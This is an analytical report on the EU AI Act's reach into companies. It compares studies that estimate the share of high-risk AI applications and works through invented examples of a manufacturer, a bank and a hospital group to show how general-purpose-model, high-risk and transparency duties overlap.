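Until the bank trains its own model, it depends on what the supplier tells it. Paul and Nandy describe a sensible division of the work, in which the bank checks that the supplier has published a training summary and relies on it. The bank then documents only what it controls itself, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its chatbot searches, and doesn't have to account for the trillions of tokens that another company collected.

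The documentation duty doesn't cover ordinary open-source models, so the bank has a weaker right to information when it fine-tunes an open model than when it builds on a closed one, although it probably needs more information. It can test an open model thoroughly, but it can't learn from tests how the developer chose or filtered the training data.

Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, from companies and civil society groups. Interviewees reported that companies often fine-tune models without the technical information they need, and that the original developers tend to distance themselves from liability once a customer has changed the model. A small legal technology firm said it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made it extremely difficult to ensure compliance in high-risk uses.

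The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a supplier can't provide all the relevant information because it doesn't know what the customer will use the product for. Better paperwork would solve only part of this, because a developer can report how its model performs on general tests, but only the bank using it can find out how it treats mortgage applicants in Lisbon. Jungheinrich was fairly satisfied with large suppliers such as Adobe and Microsoft and saw the main shortcomings among smaller ones.

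The interviews are early evidence from a small sample chosen for variety. When they took place, the model rules had applied for only a month or two, and developers of older models still had almost two years to comply. The complaints therefore show what companies lacked in 2025, but not how well the documentation works now.

A more recent study, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They examined a recruitment system that uses another firm's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, and turned the Act's high-risk requirements into questions that the system's provider would have to answer.

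The study concludes that gaps in the supplier's information could keep the provider from collecting the evidence it needs and make it harder for recruiters to oversee the system. It analyses an abstract system and doesn't measure how often real suppliers fail to answer. But the weakness it identifies in the law is plausible, because Article 53 requires a supplier to describe its model in general terms, while a high-risk provider has to show that one particular product is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

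Contracts can close some of the gap. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A large bank may be able to negotiate good terms, but a small firm will often have to accept the supplier's standard ones. Suppliers also use contracts to protect themselves. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that suppliers restrict how customers may fine-tune a model and make customers cover any fine the supplier incurs because of a customer's breach. It also warns that such terms could make an open-source model lose its exemptions, since users must be free to modify it.

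If a supplier withholds information that the Act requires, the bank can complain to the AI Office. Article 89 gives this right to downstream providers, so the bank has it when it builds a chatbot but not when it only uses a finished assistant. The complaint must give reasons and set out the facts and the provisions the supplier has allegedly broken. A complaint won't help if the supplier has met Article 53 and the bank still lacks the evidence it needs for a high-risk system. The bank would then have to run more tests of its own, negotiate for more information or choose another model.

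## Studies that count how many company applications are high-risk

The figures that people quote for the AI Act's reach into companies (5 to 15%, 18% and 25%) all measure the high-risk tier. The studies classified applications by use and were not designed to record which ones ran on a general-purpose model or who supplied it, so the figures can't show how far Chapter V reaches. Most of the classification also predates Chapter V.

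The figures are hard to compare, even as estimates of the high-risk tier, because the oldest is based on an assumption and the newest counts startups instead of applications.

### Where 5 to 15% came from

In the impact assessment published with its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that "only 5% to 15% of all AI applications" would be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of German startups, quotes this passage. Before writing the proposal, the Commission had screened a pool of AI uses, starting with 132 from a draft international standards report, to decide which belonged on the high-risk list. Screening uses for how dangerous they are doesn't measure how many companies have them.

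The consultants who calculated the law's costs for the Commission assumed that 10% of all investment in AI would go into high-risk systems. *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022) quotes their admission that "the actual proportion is unknown". The 10% is a share of investment rather than of applications, so if high-risk systems cost more to build than other systems, they would make up less than 10% of applications.

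The consultants also expected companies to react to the law. For example, a software firm might drop a feature that scores job applicants because it would make the product high-risk. The share of applications that are high-risk therefore depends partly on the rules, so a count made before the rules apply cannot establish what that share will be.

The Commission estimated what the law would cost the economy by assuming that 10% of AI investment would go into high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates the labour cost of compliance at €10,977 a year for one AI product, excluding data, outside services and extra staff. If the high-risk share of investment were 20%, the total cost would roughly double.

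Voss asked for a substitute impact assessment from the European Parliament's own experts. He argued that the sectors with high-risk uses produce up to 35% of the European economy's output, so the true share could be much higher than 10%. He was right that the 10% estimate had little evidence behind it, but his own figure is a poor replacement because sensitive sectors also use software that isn't high-risk, such as a hospital's payroll and room-booking systems. The Commission had rejected sectors as a test for this reason, noting that even a court can use AI for harmless tasks like managing documents.

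### Counts under the draft law

appliedAI, a German initiative that works with companies to speed up their use of AI, tested the estimate on 106 systems in March 2023. It took them from a public library of examples that it had built in a government-funded project. The systems belonged to ordinary business functions such as marketing, purchasing and personnel. For each one, the reviewers asked whether it was an AI system, whether the law would cover it, whether the law would ban it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, amendments proposed in Parliament in 2022 and the Council's position of November 2022.

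appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reports that 18% of the systems were high-risk and 42% low-risk, and that one might be prohibited. The reviewers couldn't classify the other 40%. Depending on how those cases turned out, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Prohibited | Total |
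|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
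| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 19 | 42 | 44 | 1 | 106 |

Human resources accounted for almost half of the high-risk systems but less than a tenth of the sample. Of the other 96 systems, only 10, or about 10%, were clearly high-risk. The overall result therefore depends heavily on how many personnel tools appliedAI happened to include in its library. A company that uses AI mostly in marketing and purchasing would have a much lower share of high-risk systems under the same rules.

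Some cases were unclear because of the draft's wording. It covered systems that assign tasks to workers, for example, but the reviewers couldn't tell where assigning a task ended and recommending one began. Nor could they tell whether a bank that must by law look for money laundering was acting on behalf of a public authority, which could have made its software a law enforcement tool. Based on its discussions with the European institutions, appliedAI reports that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. That makes a high-risk share of 58% unlikely, though appliedAI also expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe.

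*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) found a higher share of high-risk applications in a larger list. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network funded by the German research ministry, keeps a map of AI products and projects in Germany that anyone can add to. The researchers received 760 entries in autumn 2019 and removed duplicates, entries that were too vague and entries that were not about a product. Two computer scientists and a lawyer each classified the rest under the Commission's April 2021 draft, then met to discuss their differences. They agreed on how to classify 514 entries and left 21 unresolved.

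They classed 160 of the 514 systems as high-risk (31%), 39 as having only transparency duties (8%) and 315 as low-risk (61%). According to the paper's abstract, about 30% of the systems "would be regulated", but that figure matches only the high-risk share. Counting the systems with transparency duties as well, the draft would have regulated 199 (39%).

Medical devices made up 98 of the 160 high-risk systems. Without them, the high-risk share would fall from 31% to 15%, the top of the Commission's range, so the 31% is of little use to a company that makes no medical devices. The drop doesn't prove the Commission right, because leaving out the largest high-risk group would lower the share in almost any sample. Only 25 systems, or 5% of the sample, were high-risk because of a sensitive use on the Annex III list. The other 135 high-risk systems were products under EU safety laws or parts of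 such products.

The entries were hard to classify, and all three reviewers initially agreed on only 311 of the 514. They never settled whether AI that reduces noise in a hearing aid has a "safety function", or whether a sea-ice map is part of the ship that navigates by it. The classification of software that searches chats for adults approaching children depended on whether a judicial authority was using it.

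The researchers also removed entries that described a technology without a particular application, because the 2021 draft could classify only uses. They note that many of those entries would probably have fallen under the Council's later category of general-purpose systems. The sample therefore probably excludes many of the systems closest to the general-purpose models that Chapter V now regulates.

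appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) is sometimes easy to mistake for a third count, because it has 641 systems and reports that almost 3 in 10 are high-risk and about 1 in 10 unclear. The database combines appliedAI's 106 systems with 535 from Hauer and colleagues. Adding up the two earlier results gives 179 high-risk systems (28%) and 63 unclear ones (10%), so the database adds no new evidence about the share. Its value is as a collection of worked examples for companies that want to compare their own systems.

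The larger set includes all the medical devices, although the database's documentation says that it leaves out AI for particular industries such as medicine. That description is accurate only for appliedAI's library. A reader who took it literally would think that 28% was the share for general office functions.

### The startup study of 2026

The newest study is the only one of the five to use the final Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit subsidiary of the initiative behind the 2023 count, examined 628 German AI startups with funding from the Bavarian government. An AI model searched the web for what each startup offered and wrote descriptions of 2,451 uses. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then classified each use and generated an explanation. The majority vote determined the risk class, with ties going to the lower class. Two human reviewers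 checked the result.

The reviewers classified each startup by its riskiest use. A startup that sold both a harmless tool for summarising documents and a high-risk system for predicting patients' health counted as high-risk. The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 were low-risk (48.3%).

The language models classified 197 of the startups (35%) as high-risk. The human reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class and added no others to the high-risk class. The institute gives the models' accuracy as 89.6%, but it measured this against labels the reviewers chose after seeing the models' answers. People tend to accept a suggested answer, so a team that classified the startups from scratch might have agreed with the models less often.

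The information was also limited because it came from startups' websites, which describe products for customers rather than lawyers. The institute gives the example of a shift-planning system, which may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of shoppers but high-risk if it also uses the characteristics of individual employees. A website might not mention which data the system uses.

In the study, 14 of the 111 startups that build generative AI were high-risk (13%), and 66 had transparency duties (59%). Among the other 448 startups, 128 were high-risk (29%). Generative products usually run on a large general-purpose model, often another company's. So the startups that depend most on the models covered by Chapter V seem least likely to sell a high-risk system, and a high-risk percentage could be a badly misleading estimate of Chapter V's reach.

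### From startups to individual uses

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups". But the Commission's figure is a share of applications, while the 25.4% is a share of companies. The share of companies will normally be higher, because a company with several products has several chances to have a high-risk one.

The study doesn't report the share per use, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. On average, each startup had 2,451 / 628 ≈ 3.9 uses. Suppose that every use has the same probability p of being high-risk, whatever else the startup sells. The probability that none of its uses is high-risk is then (1 − p)^3.9, and the probability that at least one is high-risk should match the share of high-risk startups:

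1 − (1 − p)^3.9 = 0.254

p = 1 − 0.746^(1/3.9) ≈ 0.07

On this assumption, about 7% of uses would be high-risk, close to the bottom of the Commission's range.

The assumption is doubtful, because a startup's products tend to resemble each other. A recruitment firm's second tool, for example, will probably also deal with job applicants. High-risk uses would then cluster in fewer companies, and the true share of uses that are high-risk would be above 7%.

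If each high-risk startup had one high-risk use, 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk (25.4% / 3.9). If each had two, the share would be 13%. If all their uses were high-risk, and they had as many uses as other startups, it would be 25.4%. The average of 3.9 uses per startup is uncertain, because a language model decided from a website where one use ended and the next began. If the average were two, and each high-risk startup had one high-risk use, the share would be about 13%.

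The startup study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Commission's estimate. Its count of startups is still the right figure for a government that wants to know how many of them need help, because a startup with one high-risk product needs a quality management system and legal advice even if its other three products are not high-risk.

Classifying a large corporation by its riskiest AI use would be almost meaningless. If it had 50 independent uses, each with a 7% chance of being high-risk, the probability of at least one high-risk use would be about 97%. Nearly every large corporation would therefore count as high-risk, whether it had one high-risk system or twenty.

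Startups mostly build AI products to sell, while corporations mostly use AI in their own work and buy much of it. A study of startups would therefore count a recruitment product once, even if hundreds of companies use it, and would leave out a cash forecast that a company builds for itself. Venture capital firms and technology companies nominated many of the firms in the institute's sample, so it leans towards firms that investors noticed. The institute warns that the results may not apply to companies of other sizes.

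### Why the shares differ

The studies' results differ partly because they treat unclear cases differently. appliedAI's 2023 study included unclear systems in its total, while Hauer and colleagues and the startup study excluded them. The table shows each result calculated both ways.

| Count | What it counts | Version of the law | High-risk share with doubtful cases in the total | High-risk share without them |
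|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | Systems in business functions | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | 18% | 30% |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2023 | German AI products and projects | Draft of April 2021 | 30% | 31% |
| Database, 2024 | The two counts above, combined | The same drafts | 28% | 31% |
| Startup study, 2026 | German startups, by riskiest use | Final Act before the Omnibus | 23% | 25% |

Among the cases reviewers could classify, appliedAI and Hauer and colleagues found almost the same share to be high-risk. This is partly a coincidence, because the result came largely from personnel software in one study and from medical devices in the other. The similarity still casts some doubt on each group's interpretation. Hauer and colleagues took their result as a sign that there was "no need to fear over-regulation", while appliedAI warned that uncertainty was slowing investment and that companies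 would make less use of AI in functions such as personnel and finance.

Leaving out the doubtful cases also means assuming that they would divide in the same way as the clear ones. If most of appliedAI's unclear systems turned out to be low-risk, as the European institutions apparently expected, the high-risk share would be nearer to 18% than to 30%.

Each study also took its sample from a list compiled for another purpose, rather than drawing at random from the AI that companies use. Companies added themselves to the German map, and appliedAI chose its examples to illustrate what AI can do. A company is more likely to publicise a system that detects tumours than one that sorts its incoming post. Hauer and colleagues advise readers to take their percentages "with a large grain of salt". Their data are from 2019, before large language models were common in offices.

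### What has moved the line since

None of the counts is based on the current law. The table shows the main changes since the drafts and whether the startup study accounted for them.

| Change | Effect on the high-risk share | In the startup study? |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in Annex III, such as pricing life and health insurance | Up | Yes |
| Article 6(3) exception | Down, but only for Annex III uses | No |
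| Draft guidelines on assistants sold for almost any purpose | Up, unless sellers exclude high-risk uses | No |
| Draft guidelines on essential services | Down, where they leave a service out | No |
| Narrower definition of a safety component | Down | No |
| Machinery moved to a different part of Annex I | Down for duties under the Act | No |

Negotiators added the new entries between 2021 and 2024. Besides insurance, the entries include critical digital infrastructure, which both appliedAI and Hauer and colleagues would have had to treat differently depending on the draft. Hauer and colleagues also mention an advertising screen that changes its content according to who walks past. They couldn't classify it under the 2021 draft but thought the Council's later wording made it high-risk.

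#### The Article 6(3) exception

Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk tier, even though Annex III lists its use, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One sign of this is that it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act names four kinds of system that can qualify:

- a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicates among job applications
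- a system that improves finished human work, such as polishing the language of a letter
- a system that looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and doesn't replace the human assessment
- a system that only prepares an assessment, such as translating the documents for it

The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it has less effect in personnel departments, which had the most high-risk systems in the 2023 count. Software that scores applicants will normally stay high-risk, but supporting tools, such as a program that sorts incoming applications by document type, are more likely to qualify for the exception.

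The exception also doesn't apply to regulated products. Even if all 25 Annex III systems in Hauer and colleagues' sample had qualified for it, the high-risk share would have fallen only from 31% to 26%. The exception could make a larger difference to a bank or an insurer, whose high-risk systems will mostly fall under Annex III.

How much the exception lowers the high-risk share will depend on providers, who decide whether their own systems qualify, though an authority can challenge the decision later. Some might ignore the exception and accept the full duties out of caution, and others might stretch "preparatory" to cover a shortlist that recruiters nearly always follow. The appliedAI Institute for Europe left the exception out of its startup study because there was no official guidance on it yet, so its 25.4% figure is probably somewhat too high, even for startups.

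#### The classification guidelines

The Commission published the missing guidance as a draft on 19 May 2026. It later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. National authorities will probably start from these guidelines even though they are non-binding, so a company that disagrees with them will need to explain why.

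According to the draft guidelines, only a system's intended use determines whether it matches an entry in Annex III. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary on a Swiss data law website, points out that a company therefore can't take a system out of the high-risk tier merely by having an employee check its output. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would make little sense if fulfilling that duty ended all the others.

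This is consistent with Article 6(3), where the test is how much the system contributes to the decision, whether or not a person approves it. A recruiter who reviews a ranking of applicants still sees them in the order set by the software, so the software influences the decision. If the software only translates the applicants' certificates, the recruiter makes the assessment alone.

The largest effect on these counts could come from the Commission's view that an assistant sold for almost any purpose is also intended for high-risk uses, unless its provider consistently excludes them. The older counts include few such assistants because their data predate ChatGPT, but these products are now common in offices. A company that counted each one as high-risk could find a much larger share than any of the studies did. Many providers will probably exclude high-risk uses to avoid this classification.

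Other parts of the draft lower the share, such as its interpretation of "essential services", which excludes some bank products.

Businesses began complaining about the classification rules long before the draft, and their complaints concern uncertainty at least as much as strictness. In 2023, appliedAI reported that software vendors said their customers were very reluctant to use AI if there was any chance it was high-risk. Three years later, its sister institute objected that the Act assumes each system has one intended purpose, while many startups sell the same product to several industries. For example, software that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

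The draft answers part of this objection by explaining how to treat a product with many purposes. A firm that sells a flexible tool must now either exclude high-risk uses, and lose some customers, or meet the high-risk duties for all of them. That seems fair where the tool can decide who gets a job or a loan. It is harder to justify for a small firm whose product almost nobody uses that way, and such a firm should probably write the exclusion into its sales material now.

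Timing is a more serious problem. If the final guidelines arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have less than a year before the Annex III duties start in December 2027. A provider that learns only then that its product is high-risk may have to redesign it. The Commission is partly responsible for the delay, because Article 6(5) required it to issue the guidelines by February 2026.

#### Safety components and machinery

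The Digital Omnibus made two changes to the route for regulated products, and both lower the share of applications that count as high-risk. One narrows the definition of a safety component, leaving out functions such as quality control if their failure would endanger nobody. This should settle some of the cases that earlier reviewers couldn't classify. Hauer and colleagues, for example, were unsure about three systems that predict when a machine needs maintenance, because they didn't know whether ordinary inspections would catch a fault that the AI missed. Under the new definition, such a system would not be a safety component if the inspections prevented any danger.

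They also foresaw a problem that the new wording doesn't solve. As people come to trust the predictions, a factory may cut back inspections, which would make the software critical to safety without any change to its code.

The other change moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. Section B already covered cars, ships and aircraft. Hacker and colleagues had discussed moving product sectors this way in their 2025 study on simplifying the Act.

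The sample from Hauer and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. Excluding its 16 machinery systems from the high-risk count lowers the high-risk share from 31% to 28%. The researchers also counted 18 systems for vehicles, ships and aircraft as high-risk, although the Act's duties don't apply to those directly either. Excluding both groups leaves 126 high-risk systems out of 514, or about 25%. A similar change for medical devices would have had a far greater effect, since they account for 98 systems.

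The Omnibus changed rules as well as dates. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which finished its study before negotiators reached their agreement in May 2026, thought the law changed only dates and so expected it to make no material difference to the study's results. The error matters little for a startup that sells recruitment software, but it could be important for one that builds robots.

The lower share overstates the relief for machine manufacturers, because similar duties will eventually apply to them under the EU's machinery law. Even before the Omnibus, not every machine with AI was high-risk, because only some kinds of machinery need an assessment by an independent body.

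## One large corporation's applications counted under each set of rules

Large corporations that prepare for the AI Act list their AI applications and decide which ones are high-risk, but few publish the results. Lloyds Banking Group's director of AI, Rohit Dhawan, said in FStech's *UK financial institutions accelerate AI adoption* that the bank had over 800 models in operation, "representing more than 200 AI use cases", but he did not say what share were high-risk. Telekom, the German telecoms group, checked all its AI applications in the EU for prohibited practices and found no sign of any, but it doesn't publish how many applications it has or how many are high-risk.

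More companies have probably done this work than have published it. Under the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that Telekom describes, companies promise to identify their high-risk systems. The European Central Bank's banking supervisors reported in November 2025 that some banks were assessing themselves to find high-risk uses.

The Lloyds figures also show why a high-risk percentage needs to specify whether it counts use cases or models. The bank has about four models for each use case. If 20 of its 200 use cases were high-risk and each of these needed eight models, the high-risk share would be 10% of use cases but 20% of models.

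Legislators' estimates are no easier to apply to one company. Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act with Benifei, said that "80 to 90 percent of all AI" escapes regulation. He said this in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview with the American think tank CSIS, probably in the first half of 2022. He was describing the pyramid of uses, and his percentage was a share of all AI. He can't have meant Chapter V, which didn't exist yet.

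### A manufacturer with 200 applications

Because there are so few real figures, this section uses an invented company, a European manufacturer with 200 AI applications. That is a high number. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found a median of 39 use cases at large British banks and 49 at large international ones.

Of the 200 applications, 120 run on general-purpose models from other firms and 10 on open-weight models the manufacturer has lightly fine-tuned. The other 70 run on narrow models it trained itself for tasks such as spotting scratches on painted panels.

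| What one counts | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications whose model makes the manufacturer a model provider | 0 | 0% |
| Applications on a general-purpose model, whose developer may have duties under Chapter V | 130 | 65% |
| High-risk applications, at the Commission's lower estimate | 10 | 5% |
| High-risk applications, at the Commission's upper estimate | 30 | 15% |
| High-risk applications, at the share appliedAI found clearly high-risk | 36 | 18% |
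| High-risk applications, if all of appliedAI's unclear cases were high-risk too | 116 | 58% |

The manufacturer has no model duties for the 120 applications because other companies provide the models behind them. Its light fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, and the 70 narrow models aren't general-purpose.

The developers of the models behind the 130 applications only "may" have duties, because some older models are still in their transition period and open-source ones are partly exempt. These duties apply per model, however many applications the manufacturer builds. If all 130 applications ran on six models, there would be six sets of duties, and a 131st application on one of those models wouldn't add another.

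The lowest of the four high-risk counts is probably the best guess for this company. In its 2023 study, appliedAI judged nine out of ten personnel systems to be high-risk but found no clear case in production, purchasing or logistics. A manufacturer with about a dozen personnel tools would therefore have about 10 high-risk applications, unless its products come under one of the safety laws in Annex I.

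Products were harder to classify, even for lawyers. The German Bar Association's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the implementation of the AI Act’s rules* (2025) asked whether software that predicts when a hydraulic press needs maintenance is a safety component because maintenance prevents dangerous failures, or only if it can trigger an emergency stop. The answer matters less for presses now that the Digital Omnibus has moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach. But lifts have their own safety law, so a lift manufacturer would still have to answer the same question about its fault detection.

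### The transparency duties in Article 50

Transparency duties also apply to some of the 200 applications. ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), a presentation by the French banking and insurance supervisor, lists four such duties, two for the provider of a system and two for the deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | A chatbot that answers customers' questions about spare parts |
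| Mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them | Provider | A tool the company built to produce product pictures |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric features | Deployer | A call-centre tool that detects anger in customers' voices |
| Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A video in which a synthetic chief executive speaks Polish |

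Article 50 has several exceptions. A provider needn't tell people they are talking to a chatbot if that is obvious, and needn't mark the output of a tool that only helps with standard editing. A company can publish AI-generated text without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The manufacturer's duties therefore depend partly on whether it builds or buys a system. If it built the spare-parts chatbot itself, it must ensure that users are told they are dealing with an AI, but the seller has that duty if the manufacturer bought a chatbot sold under the seller's name. The manufacturer must disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition in both cases, because it uses the system.

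All four duties now apply, but the law doesn't prescribe a marking technique. Zenner told Sickinghe that the negotiators couldn't agree on one in 2023, so they wrote down principles and left the details to a code of practice. That code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

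A notice in a chat window costs little compared with a conformity assessment. The maximum fine for a large company is the same, though.

Suppose the manufacturer has an Article 50 duty for 39 of its applications. These are 24 chatbots and voice assistants for people outside the company, 14 tools whose pictures, videos or texts it publishes, and the call-centre tool. The count excludes the drafting assistants it bought for its staff, because their sellers must mark the output. If it had built those assistants itself, the count could be much higher, because the text of Article 50 makes no exception for internal tools.

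### How the categories overlap

An application can run on a general-purpose model, be high-risk and have transparency duties at once. Hub France IA (2025), a French AI association, combined the three properties into eight cases. The table divides the manufacturer's applications in the same way, using the lowest high-risk count.

| General-purpose model | High-risk | Article 50 duty | Applications | Example |
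|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Language model that ranks CVs |
| Yes | No | Yes | 35 | Customer chatbot |
| Yes | No | No | 91 | Translation of internal documents |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Detection of anger in customers' voices |
| No | Yes | No | 5 | Shift planning based on each worker's past performance |
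| No | No | Yes | 2 | Simple voice menu for orders |
| No | No | No | 62 | Detection of scratches on panels |

Adding up the three categories gives 130 + 10 + 39 = 179 applications, but only 138 belong to at least one of them, because some belong to more than one. The interviewing chatbot, for example, is counted three times. Adding a "high-risk share" to a "general-purpose share" to find out how much of a company the Act covers double-counts applications in the same way.

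The manufacturer has high-risk or transparency duties for 47 of the 200 applications (23.5%). The remaining 76.5% is slightly below Tudorache's range for unregulated AI. The difference comes mostly from chatbots and image generators, which were much rarer when he gave his estimate.

The type of model has little effect on the risk class. The call-centre tool, for example, runs on a small, single-purpose model, yet it is high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition. If the company used the tool on its own call-centre staff, Article 5 would normally ban it.

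In the table, only four of the ten high-risk applications run on general-purpose models, compared with 65% of all applications. Some evidence supports such a split. *Getting ready preparing the EU public administration for the AI Act* (January 2026), a report on the EU's own administration, found that generative AI was dominant among the systems as a whole, but that other types of machine learning were dominant among those that might fall under Annex III. In the 2024 British survey, firms rated 12% of their uses of foundation models as highly important to the business, compared with 16% of all AI uses. This suggests that firms first tried these models on less sensitive work, although importance to the business is not the same as risk class under the Act.

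This may not last. The same survey found that foundation models already made up 28% of AI uses in personnel departments, a share second only to that in legal departments. Personnel departments also have most of the high-risk tools in an ordinary company.

At the highest count, 116 of the applications would be high-risk. Only 70 run on narrow models, so at least 46 of the high-risk ones would have to run on general-purpose models.

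### If the manufacturer sells a model

Now change one fact. The manufacturer trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4.8 trillion tokens and sells it to other companies:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4.8 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This amount of training compute is twice the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model and one fiftieth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the model is as versatile as most language models, the manufacturer becomes its provider and has the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53, but not the safety duties in Article 55. The manufacturer can't use the open-source exemption because it charges for the model.

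The manufacturer is now the provider of one general-purpose model. It still has no model duties for the models behind the 130 applications, and the risk classes of all 200 applications do not change.

The financial risk could be out of proportion to the model's revenue, because the maximum fine depends on the company's total turnover. With a turnover of €10 billion, the manufacturer could in theory face a fine of €300 million over a model that earns it €2 million a year. Any actual fine should be far lower, but a company that mainly makes machines may still decide that selling a language model isn't worth the risk.

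### How a bank or a hospital group would differ

The next table compares the manufacturer, before it sells a model, with two other invented organisations of the same size.

| | Manufacturer | Bank | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| On a general-purpose model | 130 | 112 | 80 |
| High-risk | 10 | 28 | 90 |
| Main source of high-risk applications | Personnel tools | Credit assessment | Medical devices |
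| Usual role for those applications | Provider or deployer | Provider | Deployer |
| General-purpose models for which it is the provider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the bank's 28 high-risk applications, 20 assess customers' creditworthiness and eight are personnel tools. Much of its other AI is important to the business but not high-risk. According to ACPR, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude from the high-risk category systems used only to set loan interest rates, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and internal models that banks use only to meet supervisors' capital rules. ACPR also told banks and insurers that the high-risk areas aren't the ones where they use AI most.

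Software that only prices a mortgage isn't high-risk, but software that prices the life insurance sold with it is, because Annex III covers pricing in life and health insurance. The exception in Article 6(3) will seldom apply to credit assessment or insurance software, since both usually involve profiling.

Even the number of AI systems at the bank is uncertain. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that predates modern AI, and ACPR says it is unclear whether the Act's definition of AI includes it. The European banking and insurance authorities and the ECB tried and failed to have this settled in the Digital Omnibus. If ten of the bank's 20 credit tools used logistic regression and didn't count as AI, the high-risk share of its AI systems would fall from 14% (28 of 200) to 9.5% (18 of 190).

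The draft guidelines would also treat several connected systems as one if together they can significantly influence a decision about a person. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass the figures to a separate credit scorer. The bank may list them separately in its inventory, but the Commission would count them as one high-risk system, part of which runs on a general-purpose model.

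The hospital group has by far the largest high-risk share, at 45%. Most of the 90 applications are medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, and the group buys nearly all of them, so the device makers have the heavier duties. The group also has two deadlines, because software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first is on the Annex III list, and its duties start eight months before those for medical devices.

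Henkel and Schipmann of the device maker Siemens Healthineers complained in a lobbying paper that the definition of a high-risk system was hard to interpret and that the Act didn't explain how it fits with the EU's medical device law. The German Bar Association raised the case of a general chatbot that people use for mental health support, though its maker never intended that use. It thought the medical device law probably didn't cover such a chatbot, which would leave a harmful use outside the high-risk tier.

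### Whether 65% is realistic

The best test of the 65% is a survey of 196 firms in British finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026. Generative AI made up 56% of all the AI systems the firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Nearly all generative systems presumably run on general-purpose models, so 65% is somewhat high for a bank but not unrealistic.

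In the 2024 survey, foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees and is often used in fraud detection, was the most common type at 32%. The share of general-purpose models has clearly grown, but not necessarily by 39 percentage points. The two surveys used different terms, and the regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons.

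Third-party products made up 39% of the systems in the October survey. If 56% were generative, at least 17% must have been generative systems that the firms didn't count as third-party. Very few financial firms train large language models, so most of these were probably the firms' own applications built on somebody else's model. A company can accurately call such an application "in-house", but it usually isn't the model's provider.

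Other surveys of finance also show wide use of generative AI, but they don't give its share of applications. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), respondents reported wider use of generative AI and agents than of supervised learning, the older method behind most credit scores. The French markets regulator AMF (2026) received 100 responses to its survey and also found that generative AI was the most used technology.

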